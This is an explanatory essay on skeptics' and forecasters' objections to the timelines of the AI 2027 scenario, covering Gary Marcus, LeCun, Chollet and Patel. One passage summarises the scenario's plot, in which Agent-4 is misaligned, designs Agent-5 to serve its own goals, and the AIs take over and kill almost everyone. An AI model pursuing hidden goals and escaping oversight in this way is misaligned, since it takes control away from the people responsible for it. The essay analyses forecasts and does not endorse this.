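# Skeptics' and Forecasters' Objections to the Short Timelines of AI 2027

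## What AI 2027 predicted, and what its critics dispute

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between mid-2025 and 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote it, and the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs, published it on April 3, 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over the programming at a leading AI company in early 2027 and then the rest of the company's research. By the end of that year it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Skeptics of the underlying technology objected that this was too soon, as did professional and amateur forecasters.

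Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI, and in 2021 wrote a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly anticipated export controls on AI chips and models that reason in written steps. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the others' drafts to make them engaging. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes much of its content as guesswork, though it aims at accuracy. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that he and his co-authors tried to get the large points right and filled in specifics they knew to be individually unlikely, because a vague story is hard to argue with.

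### How a language model is made

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train the network by giving it text, having it assign a probability to every possible next word, and adjusting the weights to make the actual next word more probable. After enough repetitions over something like the whole internet, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly, which requires it to encode a lot of knowledge. Further training on instructions and good responses turns it into an assistant.

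Reinforcement learning usually comes after that. The model attempts a task many times, a test or a rater scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works best where a computer can check the result, as in programming. It works poorly for choosing which experiment to run, because the result may take months to arrive.

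Scaling means training larger networks on more data with more computing power. Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company in their story is building data centers that can train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP, 500 times as much. They attribute about half of AI progress to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

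Models trained in this way sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. A familiar example is a citation to an article that does not exist. Kokotajlo and colleagues traced some invented citations to the training itself. Raters gave higher marks to claims with sources attached, so the model learned to attach a source whether or not one existed.

### The scenario, period by period

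The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. They look impressive in demonstrations but are unreliable in practice. AI 2027 predicted that they would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a skilled non-expert scores about 70%, and would still struggle to attract users.

In late 2025 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, finishes Agent-1, a model it built mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. Agent-1 knows more facts than any person and solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but it fails at simple but long tasks, such as beating an unfamiliar video game. A cheaper version follows in late 2026, and the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

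AI 2027 largely extends straight lines on graphs through 2026. It warns that its forecast is much less certain after that, because AI starts to change the speed of AI research and the effects compound. It says the progress it predicts for 2027 could plausibly go five times slower or five times faster.

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that never finishes training because the company updates its weights every day. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. China steals it in February. In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. One lets a model carry its reasoning and memory forward as long lists of numbers, which hold far more information than written words. The other is a cycle in which engineers let a model use a lot of compute to think about problems, train a new model to reach the same answers with much less, and repeat.

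The result is Agent-3, which fully automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. But algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be with humans alone, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding labor brings diminishing returns. By June it is ten times as fast. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) and sells Agent-3-mini, a smaller version of Agent-3, to the public.

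By September, OpenBrain has built Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and together 300,000 copies push progress to about 50 times the human rate. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. When OpenBrain's staff find signs of this, a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee lets the work continue, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its own goals. Superintelligence arrives by December 2027, and in mid-2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. This delays superintelligence only until April 2028, so critics of the dates can object to both endings for much the same reason.

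### The milestones, from narrowest to broadest

Forecasters in the debate over AI 2027 often give dates for different milestones, and its authors have changed the milestones they use since 2025. The table lists the scenario's milestones in order, with dates from its race ending.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research as well as the best engineers, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
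| Automated Coder (AC) | Enough of the coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for it | None; the authors adopted the term later |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Enough of the research that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
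| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts | None; also a later term |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The first two both concern only coding, but they differ in how one would test for them. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines a superhuman coder as an AI that would let the company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead defines the Automated Coder by what a company would choose to give up.

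A researcher differs from a coder in having what *AI 2027* calls research taste, the judgment to pick good questions and learn the right lesson from an experiment. An "intelligence explosion" is a loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI does so faster. In the AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025), the speed of this loop depends heavily on how fast AI's research taste improves.

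The table has no row for AGI because people define it so differently. When the authors forecast AGI, they generally mean TED-AI, whereas OpenBrain's executives claim in July 2027 to have achieved AGI with something well short of that.

### Why 2027, and how firmly

The date for coding depends largely on one kind of measurement. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model's success rate drops to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. That length is the model's time horizon. In early 2025 the best 80% time horizon was 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it was doubling every four and a half months.

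Nikola Jurkovic's central guess was that the time horizon had to reach a month and a half of work, or roughly 250 hours. That is a thousand times the starting point of 15 minutes, which takes ten doublings. At a steady four and a half months each, ten doublings take 45 months and end in December 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take only 29 months and end in August 2027. Jurkovic gave the steady trend a 50% chance and the accelerating one 40%. Lifland weighted the two equally, and thought the required horizon on METR's tasks might be ten years, with a plausible range from one month to 1,200 years. The full model also accounted for cost, unreleased models and AI's own help with the research, but even in this simpler calculation, accelerating progress brings the date forward by 16 months.

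With inputs that loose, a forecaster ends up with a spread of probability over many years, and there is more than one way to reduce the spread to a single date. The modal year is the single most likely one. The median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two come apart when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as in this invented example:

| Year | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
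|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 22% | 32% |
| 2028 | 15% | 47% |
| 2029 | 10% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 because no other year is more likely, and the median is 2029 because the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until then. Someone with these beliefs could honestly write a story set in 2027 and still bet against its events happening that year.

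The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI in April 2025 as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. For the superhuman coder, Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project began, but it moved later during the writing. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept the scenario's dates because Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five possible futures.

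All of this was public in April 2025, but not prominent, and several newspapers later reported that the authors had been confident in the 2027 date. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a correction to the top of the website in November 2025. If 2027 passes without a superhuman coder, they will have missed on the year they thought most likely, but their 2025 medians already put its arrival after 2027.

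### Two different objections

Skeptics of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies all these systems, argue that it lacks something that more scale will not supply. They point to hallucination, general unreliability, and distribution shift. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it meets in use, and it can make a system fail on problems that look easy to a person. Another candidate for what is missing is continual learning, the lasting learning from experience that lets a new employee become a good one. The best-known of these skeptics is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* thanks him for reviewing the text.

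AI 2027 assumes that progress takes more than scaling up the models of 2025. In its scenario, Agent-2 learns daily, Agent-3 has a new kind of memory and Agent-4 learns far more efficiently, and by August 2027 OpenBrain is assuring the President that hallucinations are a thing of the past. But AI does much of the research that produces these advances. If AI can't do that research without an ability that skeptics say it lacks, humans have to develop the ability first, at human speed, and the schedule fails at its first steps. The schedule may still hold if models can automate coding without that ability, even if the skeptics are right about today's systems.

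The other objection is that people with good forecasting records give later dates. The best-known are superforecasters, whom researchers select for unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Schwarz's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the timelines supplement, put the superhuman coder at a median of 2033. Its forecasters expected the practical steps between doing well on a benchmark and doing the job to take longer, but they did not say that scaling would fail. At the 2024 rate of progress, they estimated that AI would need 18 months to learn to work without ready-made feedback such as automatic tests, compared with Lifland's estimate of six and Jurkovic's of three. They estimated 11 months for handling very large bodies of code, while Lifland and Jurkovic each estimated three.

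The skeptics' and forecasters' objections don't depend on each other. A skeptic may think language models are a dead end but still expect AGI soon because a better method seems close. A forecaster may expect language models to reach AGI, but only in the 2030s, after much slow engineering. A model that reasons well on unfamiliar problems therefore weakens the skeptics' case but doesn't settle whether the forecasters' dates are right.

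The authors moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again during 2026. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The experts and superforecasters surveyed in spring 2026 for LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) gave median forecasts more than two decades away for a much broader milestone: AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

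## Gary Marcus's argument that the timeline stacks unlikely breakthroughs

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks alone will not produce general intelligence. He read a small part of AI 2027 in draft and reviewed the whole in his newsletter after it came out. In that review, *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he mostly approved of what he took to be its purpose, frightening people into acting on the risks of AI, but he called it a work of fiction. In his view, the scenario depends on a series of unlikely breakthroughs, each of which has to happen on time for the next to begin, so a delay in one delays all the rest. He concluded that AI 2027 almost certainly underestimates how long the world has to prepare for general intelligence, "by years if not decades".

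### The record of missed dates

Marcus expected delays because AI has a long history of them. In 2012, he recalled, people were told that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017, but in 2025 the cars were running in only about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities. In 2018 Google announced Duplex, a system for carrying out real-world tasks by phone, and seven years later it still did not do everything Google had promised. In 2023 people were told that hallucinations would be gone within months. Marcus thought it inexcusable for a team of forecasters to ignore this record.

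Marcus's list contains only failures, though, and a fair count would include predictions that came true on time or early. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most, including his own, had been too slow. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, whose six-month predictions tended to take six to 18 months to come true. This evidence supports Marcus's distrust of company promises more than it supports a general rule that AI arrives late.

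His examples also differ in how reliable the technology has to be before anyone can use it. A driverless car must handle almost every situation safely before a company can remove the driver, but an AI company can use an unreliable coding agent as soon as checking its work takes less time than doing it. Hallucination is his closest parallel, because agents run on the same language models that hallucinate.

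Marcus largely accepted the scenario's picture of stumbling agents in mid-2025. But in the scenario, Agent-1 is "great" at helping with AI research by the end of that year, and he thought so much progress in six months would be phenomenal. He expected agents like Agent-1 to remain demonstrations, still being debugged, for years.

For programming, that was too pessimistic. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5. The essay's author, who had programmed for almost four decades, stopped writing code by hand at about that time. This is one programmer's experience, and it doesn't show how much agents were speeding up AI research, which was Agent-1's purpose. But within months of Marcus's review, coding agents were clearly more than demonstrations.

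### Agents without a mechanism

Marcus also complained that AI 2027 never explains how anyone builds its later AIs. In the scenario, Agent-2 learns continuously from January 2027, which Marcus described as a full solution to a difficult, long-standing problem in machine learning. Copies of Agent-2 produce training data day and night in three huge data centers, while two more update its weights. Marcus pointed out that small daily improvements need not add up to a leap, since GPT-4 had been getting a little better all the time since 2022 and OpenAI still had nothing it could call GPT-5.

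Agent-3 follows about three months later. It has a new kind of memory and reasons in lists of numbers, which the scenario calls "neuralese". Marcus replied that researchers had worked on memory for decades with relatively little success, and compared neuralese to the "positronic brain" of *Star Trek*. Agent-4 then makes "substantial algorithmic strides" that the scenario never specifies.

Some of this is unfair, because AI 2027 does explain what neuralese is and how the accompanying training cycle would work. But it gives no good reason to expect either to succeed by March 2027. It is debatable whether a forecast needs one. Chipmakers kept doubling the density of their chips for decades through inventions that nobody could have named at the start, and a forecaster who trusted the trend did better than one who waited to learn the mechanism. But trends do end, and Marcus accused the scenario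 of assuming that every exponential continues indefinitely. He also considered METR's graph of time horizons flawed.

Marcus's more specific complaint concerns synthetic data, which is training material that a computer generates. A program can produce endless math problems and check the answers, and much the same is true of code. Marcus agreed that companies had made considerable gains in both areas by training on such material. But he argued that nobody knows how to do this for questions such as how a drone war between India and Pakistan would unfold, or how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy. There is no answer to check against, and people barely know which questions to ask. Developers of driverless cars had used synthetic data for close to a decade without solving their problem.

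This distinction weakens the scenario's later milestones more than its first. A superhuman coder's work can mostly be checked, and Marcus himself wrote that the timelines supplement made "a decent argument" that one might exist by 2027. AI research is only partly checkable. A company can measure whether a new training method produces a better model, but choosing which experiment to run takes research taste. AGI in the authors' sense covers virtually all cognitive tasks, including those involving wars and tariffs.

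### Eight conditions at 5% each

Marcus then put numbers on the long shots. He supposed that the scenario needs eight conditions, that each has a 1 in 20 chance, and that all are statistically independent, meaning that whether one comes true has no effect on the chances of the others. Independent probabilities multiply:

0.05 × 0.05 × … × 0.05 (eight times) = 0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹

That is about 1 in 26 billion. Marcus called 5% generous, "perhaps to the point of being ridiculous", and said an asteroid was vastly more likely to hit him.

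Marcus's arithmetic is right, but it applies to AI 2027's entire "race" ending, in which AI takes over without a fight and by 2035 has replaced humanity with bioengineered, human-like pets. Marcus did not list his eight conditions, but those he mentioned include reliable agents, neuralese, particular political choices, machines with particular motives, and people who put up no resistance. Only the first two affect when AGI arrives. Multiplying two 5% probabilities gives 1 in 400, which is still small but is 64 million times the figure he reached.

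Any detailed story about the future is very unlikely to come true in every detail. AI 2027 acknowledges this on its opening page, calling its scenario "one of many possible futures", but Marcus was right to warn that readers forget it. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described a politically active woman called Linda. Most people judged it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This cannot be correct, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Extra detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, so the low probability of the whole scenario tells us almost nothing about the probability of one part of it, such as AGI by the end of 2027.

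It is also doubtful that the steps are independent, which Marcus said he assumed only for simplicity. In the scenario each AI helps to build the next, so success at one step makes the next more likely. The correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given that the first has happened, and so on. If the first step has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once everything before it has worked, the result is 0.05 × 0.8⁷, or about 1%. That is hundreds of millions of times Marcus's figure, even though the first step is just as unlikely. Success can also make a later step less likely, for instance if a powerful Agent-3 frightens governments into stopping the work, but most of the technical steps in AI 2027 reinforce one another.

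Some steps may also have substitutes. If neuralese fails, another method might give models a long memory. If five independent methods each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

That leaves the 5% itself, which Marcus supposed and did not derive from anything. Because the calculation raises it to the eighth power, the answer depends almost entirely on it:

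| Chance of each step | Chance that all eight happen |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 1 in 26 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |

Someone who gives each step an 80% chance should still expect the full sequence to fail five times out of six. For the sequence to have even odds, each step needs about a 92% chance. So Marcus's general argument, that a schedule with many necessary steps will probably slip somewhere, holds without his numbers.

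Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can't show how late superintelligence would be, because it counts a step that arrives a month late as a complete failure. Adding up the delays makes more sense when the steps follow one another. Eight delays of three months each would move the arrival of superintelligence from late 2027 to late 2029, and eight delays of a year would move it to 2035. Which of these is more realistic depends on how hard each step is, which the calculation doesn't measure.

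Marcus was much more modest near the end of the same review, writing that he highly doubted AGI would arrive in three years but couldn't promise that it wouldn't arrive in ten. Later in 2025 he told the forecaster Peter Wildeford on Twitter that they might agree on 8 to 15 years, and that four seemed "awfully unlikely".

Marcus's modest claim, that AGI will probably not arrive within three years, is fairly close to what the scenario's authors believed. Lifland's median for AGI in April 2025 was 2031, so he also thought it would probably take more than three years. By Marcus's reading, only one of the three forecasts in the timelines supplement gave the superhuman coder even a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. His modest claim conflicts mainly with Kokotajlo's median of 2028, and it does not depend on eight conditions at 5%.

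### The debate of June 2025

Marcus and Kokotajlo debated this in June 2025 on a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast of about two hours, *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*. They were joined by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has created several benchmarks for measuring AI progress. Kokotajlo gave 2028 as his median for AGI, based on trends in computing power. Marcus answered that the basic problems of cognition he had described in 2001 remained unsolved, and that current AI could not even play chess reliably. Hendrycks thought there were years, not decades, in which to prevent a catastrophe.

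They also discussed a forecasting method called "benchmarks plus gaps". The forecaster extrapolates scores on existing benchmarks until they reach the top, then estimates how much longer AI will need for everything the benchmarks leave out. The method therefore assumes one of the skeptics' main points, that an AI can pass all the tests without being AGI. The remaining disagreement is about the size of the gaps. In their supplement, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that individual gaps, such as working without ready-made feedback, would take months to close. Marcus saw the same gaps he had identified 24 years earlier, and thought that performance had improved but that the gaps had not been solved in principle.

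Those positions are hard to reconcile because they rely on different kinds of evidence. If performance on a task keeps improving, a forecaster can extrapolate to when it will be good enough for the job, even if no one has solved the underlying problem. Marcus rejects that extrapolation because he thinks a system without the right machinery will keep failing in unfamiliar cases, however well it does on familiar ones.

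The three disagreed less about policy than about timelines, and their policy views did not split as their forecast dates might suggest. According to an automatically generated summary of the recording, also titled *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025), Marcus questioned the common view that stopping AI development is impossible. He had become less hopeful that politics would spread the benefits of AI fairly, which made stopping more attractive to him. Kokotajlo thought stopping was reasonable if the current path leads somewhere horrible, and preferred to develop AI slowly, with pauses to study each stage. Hendrycks was skeptical about stopping at that point and wanted countries to agree first to ban fully automated AI research, the process that drives the AI 2027 scenario.

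In September 2026 Marcus was still calling for outside regulation of AI companies, in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), so his later dates don't come from a lack of concern.

### Coding agents and symbolic AI

By April 2026, Marcus was praising the kind of system whose arrival he had doubted. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he applied that description to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But he denied that it vindicated the companies' strategy of scaling, writing that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic".

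Symbolic AI is the older tradition of programming a computer with explicit rules, so that the same input always gives the same result. A neurosymbolic system combines such rules with a neural network, an approach Marcus had recommended for 25 years. His evidence was the leaked source code of Claude Code. At the center of the code he found a 3,167-line file made up largely of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He argued that Anthropic wrote those rules because a language model alone is too erratic where patterns have to be exactly right. He also classed several of Google DeepMind's best-known systems as neurosymbolic, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems.

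An otherwise sympathetic reader pointed out in the comments under his post that developers have surrounded language models with symbolic code almost from the start, and that as early as GPT-3 they screened for bad outputs by matching strings of text. If ordinary code around a model makes it neurosymbolic, then nearly every AI product has been neurosymbolic for years, and the label can't explain why coding agents suddenly got better.

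The timing also suggests that the models drove the leap in coding. Anthropic had released Claude Code in early 2025, but *November Inflection* dates the leap to the arrival of new models that November. The essay quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who described models improving step by step until they cross "an invisible capability line". It also gives the surrounding software some credit, describing the advance as Opus 4.5 coupled with Claude Code. Measuring how much each contributed would require running an old model in the new software and a new model in the old software, then comparing both with the full system, rather than counting a file's lines and branches.

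Marcus's explanation, if correct, also would not obviously put AGI further away, since AI 2027 doesn't rely on scaling alone. If symbolic methods were a missing ingredient and companies have begun to add them, one obstacle has gone sooner than he expected. Marcus replies that only the first of the four steps he set out in his 2020 article, *The Next Decade in AI*, is complete. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, a summary of an onstage interview at the 2026 Bug Bash conference, he thinks AI still needs better ways to build models of the world, to reason about time and space, and to extract structure from raw data. He expects these to take at least a decade.

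### Marcus's position in late 2026

Marcus held to that view through the autumn. On August 31 Elon Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) seriously doubted this in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, writing that machines still made things up and had solved essentially none of the ten challenges he had set at the end of 2024. In November, Marcus (2026) admitted in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that AI companies' high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He acknowledged an argument that reliability was improving, but doubted that it would improve fast enough to justify the investment.

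A week later the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the news "truly, genuinely amazing". He stressed that Alpöge had guided the AI for months, and reasoned that AGI would not have needed him. This is a good argument that AGI had not arrived by November 2026, but it doesn't count against AI 2027, in which human researchers are still working alongside Agent-2 in January 2027.

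The proof fits what Marcus said about synthetic data in 2025, since mathematics is the clearest example of a field where a computer can check the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, drew a more alarming conclusion from this. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky argued that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. If he is right, the limit Marcus identified would hold back AI on wars and tariffs but would not stop the scenario's feedback loop.

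In December 2026 Marcus told the GITEX conference in Dubai that his number one prediction was that AGI would not arrive in 2027. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report of the speech, *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, defines AGI as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks at a human level. The scenario's authors had forecast a month earlier that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Since that milestone covers only AI research, both predictions could be correct.

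## Arguments that scaling language models will not produce general intelligence

Marcus doubts the schedule because he thinks neural networks generalize within the range of their training data but fail outside it. Other skeptics think language models lack something else. Yann LeCun thinks they lack a model of the physical world, François Chollet the ability to pick up new skills efficiently, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the ability to retain what they learn from experience. To conclude from any of these gaps that general intelligence will arrive late, a skeptic must also believe that the missing ability will take many years to build. AI 2027 mostly disputes that second belief.

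### Generalizing beyond the training data

In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus described a small network that learns to copy four-digit binary numbers. Its training examples are all even numbers, which in binary end in 0. The network copies new even numbers correctly, but when it gets 1111 it typically answers 1110.

This happens because training adjusts each connection in proportion to the signal that passes through it. The last input digit is 0 in every example, so the connections leading out of it carry no signal and never change. The correct last output digit is also 0 in every example, so training only pushes that output toward 0. What the network learns about copying the other three digits doesn't carry over to the last one. A person who sees the same examples usually infers a rule, f(x) = x, and applies it to any x. Marcus concluded that a mind needs rules of this kind, with variables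 that can take values it has never encountered.

This failure depends on how the network is wired, though. If the same weights process every digit, whatever the network learns from the first digit also applies to the last, and it can copy 1111. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, reuse their weights across positions. Scale also helps, because few problems are wholly unlike anything in a training set that includes much of the internet. A model can often break an unfamiliar problem into familiar steps.

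Later versions of the argument therefore concern things that more text might never cover. Some skeptics call the hardest case hyperpolation. Interpolation fills a gap between known examples, and extrapolation continues a pattern past the last one. Hyperpolation moves in a direction in which the examples never varied, as with the last digit in Marcus's experiment. Skeptics think creative research often requires hyperpolation.

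The philosopher Toby Ord grants that AI is starting to automate mathematical proofs, but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) quoted Ord's essay and responded that AI had just solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, without being able to do either.

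The strong version of the argument, that models only rearrange what is close to their training examples, now looks wrong for mathematics, because models have found proofs that nobody had found before and that can't have been in the training data. A weaker version is still plausible, in which models search extremely well but only within fields that people have already laid out. The AI 2027 scenario may not require more than that before its AIs start doing most of the research.

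### Predicting text and modeling the world

LeCun, who won a Turing Award in 2018 for his work on deep learning, doubts that text contains enough to learn from. He left Meta to build what he calls world models at the startup AMI Labs. At a conference in July 2026, he explained why he considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is limited. The next second of a video can unfold in far more ways than a program could list, and most of the differences, such as how each leaf on a tree moves, don't matter. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network compresses what it sees into an abstract description, and another predicts the next description instead of the next image. The system can ignore the leaves but still has to predict where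 a car is going. LeCun dismissed predicting pixels as a false problem in his lecture at the ECCV 2026 computer vision conference, according to 雷峰网's Chinese account, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

LeCun made the general case again in Seoul on October 12, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which relays a report from *The Korea Herald*, he pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that drives itself everywhere. He took this as evidence of a huge gap between understanding language and understanding the world. A system with a world model would learn physical laws and causes, and use them to predict the results of its own actions.

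The comparison is too generous to the teenager, who has already spent about 16 years watching how objects move. But LeCun could argue that this supports his view, since the teenager built a world model during those years.

In the same remarks, LeCun said that next-word prediction does very well at programming and mathematics because the sequences there are predictable. That concession matters a lot for AI 2027, whose superhuman coder and AI researchers work entirely on computers. If LeCun is right, language models will be poor at robotics, and perhaps at much scientific work that depends on physical intuition, but his argument gives no reason to expect them to be poor at writing the code for an AI experiment. It is less clear whether they would be good at choosing the experiment, since the results of a training run are not predictable in the way a proof is.

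In his Seoul remarks, LeCun spoke about language models in general and mentioned neither AI 2027 nor a date for AGI. He is much less worried than Marcus. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded".

### Learning new skills efficiently

Chollet created the ARC-AGI benchmarks and co-founded ARC Prize, the organization that runs them. His argument begins by distinguishing skill from intelligence. A chess program can beat every human at chess and still be unable to learn checkers. Its skill came from its programmers or from millions of practice games. If two players reach the same level in an unfamiliar game, one after 20 moves and the other after 20,000, a test of final skill would score them equally, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

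ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, scaling improves models largely by giving them more practice, which works for any task with plenty of data but fails on new tasks, and ordinary life and research keep producing those. Chollet thought the industry's focus on language models was harmful. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints his 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years.

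Chollet's organization, ARC Prize, had changed its position somewhat by September 2026. It published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* after Chollet had reviewed a draft. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, and ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to play them. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels in a setup that let it keep its private reasoning from one move to the next.

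ARC Prize called this a major milestone and meaningful progress toward generalization, but not AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, so it hasn't simply changed its standard after the fact. Still, its staff had predicted what would separate humans from machines, and that prediction failed within months of the launch.

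Chollet may have been right that just enlarging the models of 2023 would not have been enough. Since then, companies have trained models to reason at length before they act. If that was what the models lacked, it took a few years to add, which does little to support a forecast of decades. The post does not discuss AI 2027, but it ends by saying that ARC Prize is exploring how its next benchmarks might evaluate AI that improves itself, which is close to the scenario's subject.

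### Learning that lasts

Companies normally freeze a model's weights before they release it. Anything the model later learns from a user stays in its context, the text it can consider at one time, and is lost when the session ends unless another program saves notes. A new employee may be less useful than the model on the first day, but far more useful six months later, after absorbing hundreds of small corrections.

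Patel became one of the best-known advocates of this argument in 2025. Limitless Podcast summarizes his view that year as a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, but he thought that people who expected capable chatbots to automate office work had a naive idea of what a job involves. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he made the same point about much stronger models, writing that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor.

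Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that training a model to imitate people can't turn it into a continual learner, and doubts that companies can fix this by modifying the later stages of training. If he is right, they would have to start with a different kind of system.

Products may not learn this way for a more mundane reason. A company that replaces its main model every few months has little reason to teach the old one each customer's preferences, because every customer would need a separate copy and would have to start again after each upgrade. Software can also do part of the job by keeping records. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored higher when it could retain its earlier reasoning and compress a long history. But that result involves memory within one task, and doesn't show that a model would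 get better at its job over months by learning from experience.

Speed of learning also matters. If a person needs five demonstrations of a task and a model needs 100 times as many, someone has to provide 500, which few managers would do. When the task is programming, a company can generate the demonstrations by computer. This is one reason the continually learning Agent-2 in AI 2027 is more plausible than a continually learning office assistant. Another is that OpenBrain has to maintain only one main line of models, not a separate one for each customer.

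#### Lunt's reply to AI 2027

Taylor Lunt, who works with language models on programming problems, wrote a reply to AI 2027 in 2025. Lunt accepted its forecasts of computing power but thought its dates were guesswork. Lunt had not read all 193 pages of the supporting material.

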